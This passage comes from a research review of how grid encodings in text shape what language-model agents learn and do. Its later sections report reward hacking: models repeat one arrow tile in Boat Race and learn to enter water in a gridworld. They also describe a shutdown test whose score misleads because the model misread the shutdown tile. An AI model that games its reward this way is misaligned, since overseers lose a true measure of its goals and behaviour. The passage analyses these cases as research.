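Chen and colleagues tentatively suggest that the extra reward interferes with the task because the model has to pursue two objectives at once. Their own method finishes teaching state prediction before reinforcement learning begins, so the reward depends only on the task. The shaping results in the previous section suggest one way this interference could arise. A bonus for a correct description isn't potential-based, and a model can earn it without moving any box closer to its target. The study doesn't report whether the models did this.

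The full results only partly fit the interference explanation. Across the four small models, adding the description reward did better than coordinates alone in seven of eight comparisons on Sokoban and FrozenLake. It did much worse on Sudoku, where no model with the description reward solved more than 0.1% of puzzles. Interference may therefore depend on the task. Chen and colleagues also warn that their version of VAGEN may not be its best configuration.

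Zhang and colleagues tested a related idea by training models to predict observations during reinforcement learning, without rewarding the predictions. For the 4-billion-weight model that had already learned to predict responses, this lowered single-attempt success from 7.2% to 5.9% but raised success over sixteen attempts from 19.1% to 20.2%. In the larger model, single-attempt success rose and success over sixteen attempts fell. These results are not clear evidence that learning to predict during reinforcement learning harms the main task.

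### Which text format do prompted models read best?

Jain and Grossmann (2025), in *Guiding Exploration in Reinforcement Learning Through LLM-Augmented Observations*, compared four ways of describing a grid to a prompted model, Llama 3 70B:

| Format | Example or description |
|---|---|
| Sentences | "There is a red key at position (3,2)." |
| Symbol grid | a map with arrows for the agent's direction and a legend |
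| List | ('red' key, (3,2)) |
| Relative description | what lies ahead, behind, left or right, with distances |

They judged the symbol grid the most consistent and reliable of the four formats but gave no scores for any of them. In 30 sampled suggestions made from symbol grids, the model read the grid correctly 76% of the time and suggested the best action 73% of the time.

The language model didn't learn from reward in this study. Its suggestions were an extra input to a separate PPO agent, which could learn to follow or ignore them. In the hardest of three tasks, a suggestion every five steps raised the PPO agent's success rate from 17.2% to 29.5%. Jain and Grossmann didn't train PPO agents with suggestions based on the other formats, so the comparison doesn't show how the text format affects the agent's learning.

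Their preference for symbols doesn't contradict the benefit Chen and colleagues found from coordinates. The 70B model is far larger than the ones Chen and colleagues trained, its map came with a legend, and it only had to suggest one action at a time. Model size may also affect whether coordinates help without further training. With prompting alone, coordinates raised GPT-OSS-20B's success rate on Sokoban from 45.8% to 55.1% but didn't help the 1.5B model.

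Reading a grid is also a different skill from writing one. *Learning to Draw ASCII Improves Spatial Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) tested three styles of symbol grid and found that models understood layouts more reliably than they constructed them. Training models to construct layouts also improved their spatial reasoning when the input was plain sentences. This may help explain why writing out the next board was useful practice for the Sokoban models, although the study didn't test agents trained on reward.

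### When a prompted agent makes a bad move

A model may make a bad move because the text obscured part of the board, or because the model read the board correctly and still chose badly. Researchers try to tell these cases apart with probes, small classifiers trained to read information from a model's internal activity.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B on fully visible MiniGrid mazes. To limit tokenisation problems, the researchers wrote each cell as one token and numbered the rows and columns. The average share of optimal moves still fell as the mazes grew, from 97.3% in 7 × 7 mazes to 78.7% in 15 × 15 mazes.

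Rotating, reflecting or transposing the mazes made no significant difference to performance. This result can't rule out an effect from the longer token distance between vertical neighbours. Transposing a maze swaps its vertical and horizontal moves, so the gains and losses would tend to cancel across many random mazes. Comparing the model's accuracy on vertical and horizontal moves would be a more direct test.

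A probe recovered about 70% of the maze's cells from the model's activity. It usually placed the agent and the goal within two cells of their true positions but often missed walls. On average, 58% of the model's wrong moves would have been correct on the map the probe recovered, which suggests that many errors came from an imprecise internal map. This is only indirect evidence that the model used such a map. Changing the activity in a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts, although changing all layers at once always did. Arghal and colleagues suggest that other grid encodings might reveal information that their probes missed.

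Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, found errors of the other kind, in which a model fails to use information it represents. They tested three prompted language models in 5 × 5 grids, where the agent sees only neighbouring cells but keeps a record of those it has seen. They trained a linear probe on the models' activations to rank the possible moves by the remaining distance to the goal on the known map. In 34% to 58% of situations, depending on the model, the probe identified the best move but the model chose a worse one. In less than 2% of situations, the model chose the best move but the probe did not identify it.

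A probe may correctly read information that the model doesn't normally use to choose a move. Luo and colleagues therefore altered the models' activity along directions associated with differences in value, which raised Qwen2.5-7B's success rate from 14% to 30% and those of the two larger models by 6 and 9 points. Their controller also replaced some impossible moves with valid ones, which may account for part of the gain. Still, the results suggest that rewriting the grid more clearly won't fix every bad move. Training on reward could strengthen the link between the values inside a model and its choices, but Luo and colleagues didn't train the models this way.

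### Symbols that bring their own meaning

The closest evidence that text can affect what an agent seeks also comes from prompted models. Arghal and colleagues placed a key, written as K, in mazes with no door to unlock. GPT-OSS-20B still collected the key in 17% of runs. It rarely made a wrong move, but 75% of those it made went towards the key.

They suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. Another possible explanation is the instructions, which described K as a key and explained at length how to unlock doors, even when the maze had no doors. Calling the same object a pebble would help show whether the word "key" draws the model to it.

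*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) reports a similar case in text versions of the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small test environments. In one environment, a tile marked "I" can shut the agent down. The prompt didn't explain the symbols, and Qwen3-235B-Thinking took the tile for something to collect. It walked onto the tile, and when it was shut down, it concluded that it had picked the object up. It received a high safety score because it hadn't avoided interruption, which is what the test measures. Someone who saw only the score could mistake this misreading for a willingness to accept shutdown.

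### Do models trained on reward acquire different goals?

Chen and colleagues measured whether their trained models succeeded and how varied their attempts were. They didn't place two possible goals in the same grid, as the maze experiments with cheese and dishes did, or measure whether the models had begun to avoid something harmless. Their results therefore show that format affects learning, but not whether it affects goals.

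Çağatan and Zhao looked for unintended behaviour after training on reward. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion weights in four of the text gridworlds. In one, the agent must cross an island to a goal without entering the water. Models with up to 7 billion weights learned to head for the water instead. At 14 billion, the model learned to reach the goal in only one of three training runs.

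Çağatan and Zhao conclude from recorded runs that the models mistook water for the goal, probably because entering either one ends the episode. The reward then reinforced the mistake, because each step took away 1 point and GRPO compared attempts in groups of four. If none of the four reached the goal, GRPO could favour an attempt that ended quickly in the water over one that wandered for longer.

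This is the clearest case among these studies of a language model learning from reward to approach the wrong thing. But every model received the same kind of symbol grid, so we can't conclude from the study that the encoding caused it. A model that had correctly identified the water might also learn to enter it if doing so was penalized less than wandering. Training the same models with the water and goal symbols swapped, or with their names and coordinates written out, would help distinguish these explanations.

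Another environment, Boat Race, rewards an agent for crossing arrow tiles on a circuit. The trained models stepped back and forth over one arrow instead of completing laps. The reward explains this behaviour without assuming that the models misread any symbols, because each repetition earned points, just as repeated steps to the right earned the shaping bonus.

Chen and colleagues' puzzles provide a simple way to test whether training attaches a goal to a symbol. In Sokoban, O marks the target for a box, while in FrozenLake it marks a hole the player must avoid. A model trained on Sokoban succeeded in 15.9% of single attempts at FrozenLake, compared with 17.2% for an untrained model. This small difference is little evidence that the trained model was drawn to O, but the researchers didn't report how often each model fell into a hole. Counting those falls, then repeating the test with a different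 letter for the holes, would show whether the model had learned to approach the symbol itself.
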